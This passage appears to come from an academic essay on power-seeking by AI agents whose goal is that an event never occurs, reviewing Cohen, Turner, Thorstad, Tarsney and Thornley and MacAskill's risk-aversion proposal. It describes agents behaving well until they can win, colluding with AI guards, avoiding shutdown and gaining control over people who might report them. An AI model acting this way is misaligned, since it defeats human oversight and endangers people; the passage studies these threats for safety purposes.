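A well-protected agent therefore has good reason to be cautious. Cohen gives a similar reason why the agent would not tamper with its own code. Once it is almost sure of maximal reward, trying anything new looks dangerous. Likewise, if the comet defence raises the probability from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, the gain is less than one in a million, so the defence is worthwhile only if its chance of provoking trouble is smaller than that.

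An endless horizon reverses this caution if resources are free. With 10 units, the agent will probably get through 100 periods, but it has only an even chance of lasting about 71,000, and the event is certain to happen eventually. If its only alternative is to stay at that level of protection, the agent will accept a 99% risk of immediate failure for a 1% chance of protection that keeps improving.

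Cohen expects people to switch off an agent that tampers noticeably before securing its position. He therefore doubts that his argument applies to agents only somewhat more capable than today's. An agent that expects shutdown would do better to behave well until it can win.

Cohen also doubts that people could rely on other AI systems to guard against such an agent. The agent could offer to build a helper that secures maximal reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. It would give up little by doing so, because rewards have an upper limit. One agent can have a perfect reading without lowering anyone else's, and the same comet defence can protect both. Designers could give two agents opposite goals, but Cohen considers that unstable because one might gain an advantage and then keep it.

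### What the power-seeking theorems show

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares studied whether agents would seek power whatever their goals. Bensinger (2015) summarises their work in *From the MIRI Blog*. They model a universe divided into regions, where an agent cares about the state of some regions and can collect resources from others. The agent nearly always takes resources from regions it doesn't care about if it gains more than it uses up in extracting them. It trades with others only while trade gains it more than force would. An agent that guards a camera fits this model well, because it cares about one small region and nothing else.

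The best-known theorems come from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad restates and criticises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how much future reward an agent could expect from there, averaged over possible reward functions. They prove that states with more options tend to have more power, and that actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal.

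"Tend to" means in most of the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. Suppose a patient agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and each state has a different reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of the shuffles, so in the other three-quarters the agent does better by avoiding it.

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent can find power useful without seeking enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about what the agent will do. Most shuffles of his own values might favour robbing an old lady over helping her across the road, but he could hardly have ended up with those values.

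He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The theorems then imply that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, which would make the danger easy to fix. But if a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much like shutdown, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

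These are strong objections to predicting what an agent will do without knowing its goals, but they have less force when the goal is purely the absence of an event. The incentive to add protection follows from the hazard calculation, and the agent has no other values to weigh against it. The theorems about shuffled rewards are also a poor guide to this agent, because it gives the same score to every state in which the event doesn't happen, including shutdown.

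Thorstad's argument raises doubts about whether training would produce such an agent. He asked GPT-4o whether, if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It answered no, on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence of how an agent would act, but it shows that a model can take into account considerations that its instructions leave out.

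Dmitri Gallow, another critic, accepts that agents may tend to keep their options open. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people could close off options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with. This wouldn't restrain an agent that only wants an alarm to stay silent, because it values other people only if they make the alarm less likely to sound.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth on both sides of that question. He measures power by the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that an agent can bring about. He proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer a position that offers every lottery another position offers and more besides. If the position with more lotteries extends the range in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it.

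Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict how agents with unknown goals will choose. The table applies his proof to four possible outcomes. One agent scores 0 if one particular bad outcome happens and 1 otherwise, while the other scores 1 if one particular good outcome happens and 0 otherwise.

| Power on offer | Expected score with one bad outcome | Expected score with one good outcome |
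|---|---|---|
| Rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely | 1 | 1/3 |
| Give any one outcome a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent whose goal is defined by the absence of an event resembles the agent with a single bad outcome. The power to rule outcomes out is more useful to it than the power to bring about a particular one. For example, it would benefit from control over the causes of the event or over the people who could report it.

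Tarsney also argues that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already have very good prospects or would lose a lot by seeking it. An agent with 10 units of protection has very good prospects if it has to prevent the event for 100 periods, but none if it has to prevent it for ever.

### Making agents averse to risk

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training AI systems so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. In their running example, the AI values w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which never exceeds 1. A rebellion with a 50% chance of winning the whole universe is worth at most 0.5 to it. If the AI sees a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it, an offer of about $394 is worth slightly more than the rebellion. That is about 10 cents a day when spread out as a wage. An AI that valued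 every dollar equally would demand more than half the universe not to rebel, even if it fully trusted the promise.

An event-absence goal can produce this attitude without special training. If each unit halves the hazard, n units give a chance of roughly 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 1 − e^(−0.69n), that no event occurs in 100 periods. Thornley and MacAskill recommend the same kind of curve. The agent prefers two guaranteed units, which give it a 0.78 chance of success, to a coin toss between complete protection and none, which gives it a 0.68 chance. A small, reliable payment could therefore keep it from gambling on a takeover.

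Thornley and MacAskill hope that training an AI to be risk-averse in resources will also shape its final values, because the AI will end up with values that make risk aversion sensible. But a goal defined purely by the absence of an event can also make risk aversion sensible, so the training might leave such a goal in place.

The necessary payment also grows with the horizon. For 10,000 periods, the agent needs at least 8 units to prefer them to the coin toss. If the event must never happen, no single payment is enough, because the remaining hazard stays constant and above zero. Under the halving rule, paying one unit before every period gives a 0.99 chance that the event never happens. If n units instead lower the hazard to 0.01/(1 + n), the same payments fail, because the hazards have an infinite sum.

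Risk aversion makes gambles less attractive, but it gives the agent no reason to turn down extra protection that it can get safely. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that payments would not restrain an extremely powerful AI that was nearly certain of winning.

They also expect a risk-averse AI to care a great deal about catastrophes. Payment can still persuade it to accept some extra risk, because it could spend the money on making a catastrophe less bad. An AI that cares about human welfare, for example, could help some people even if the world as a whole went badly. But an agent whose only goal is that an alarm never sounds has failed completely once it does, so money is useful to it only for making the alarm less likely.

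Thornley and MacAskill advise against combining their kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare without other constraints. They warn that such an AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small risk of something worse. They prefer AI systems that follow instructions within limits. The same concern applies to an agent that must prevent an event forever, since it too could justify extreme measures by a small reduction in risk.

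Early results suggest that developers can train this attitude. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports using a written description of the desired character, instead of labelled examples, to make agents more risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill cite experiments in which risk aversion learned with small sums carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically large ones. Both results concern how models choose between gambles, so they don't show whether an agent that could safely gain more certainty would ever stop seeking it.
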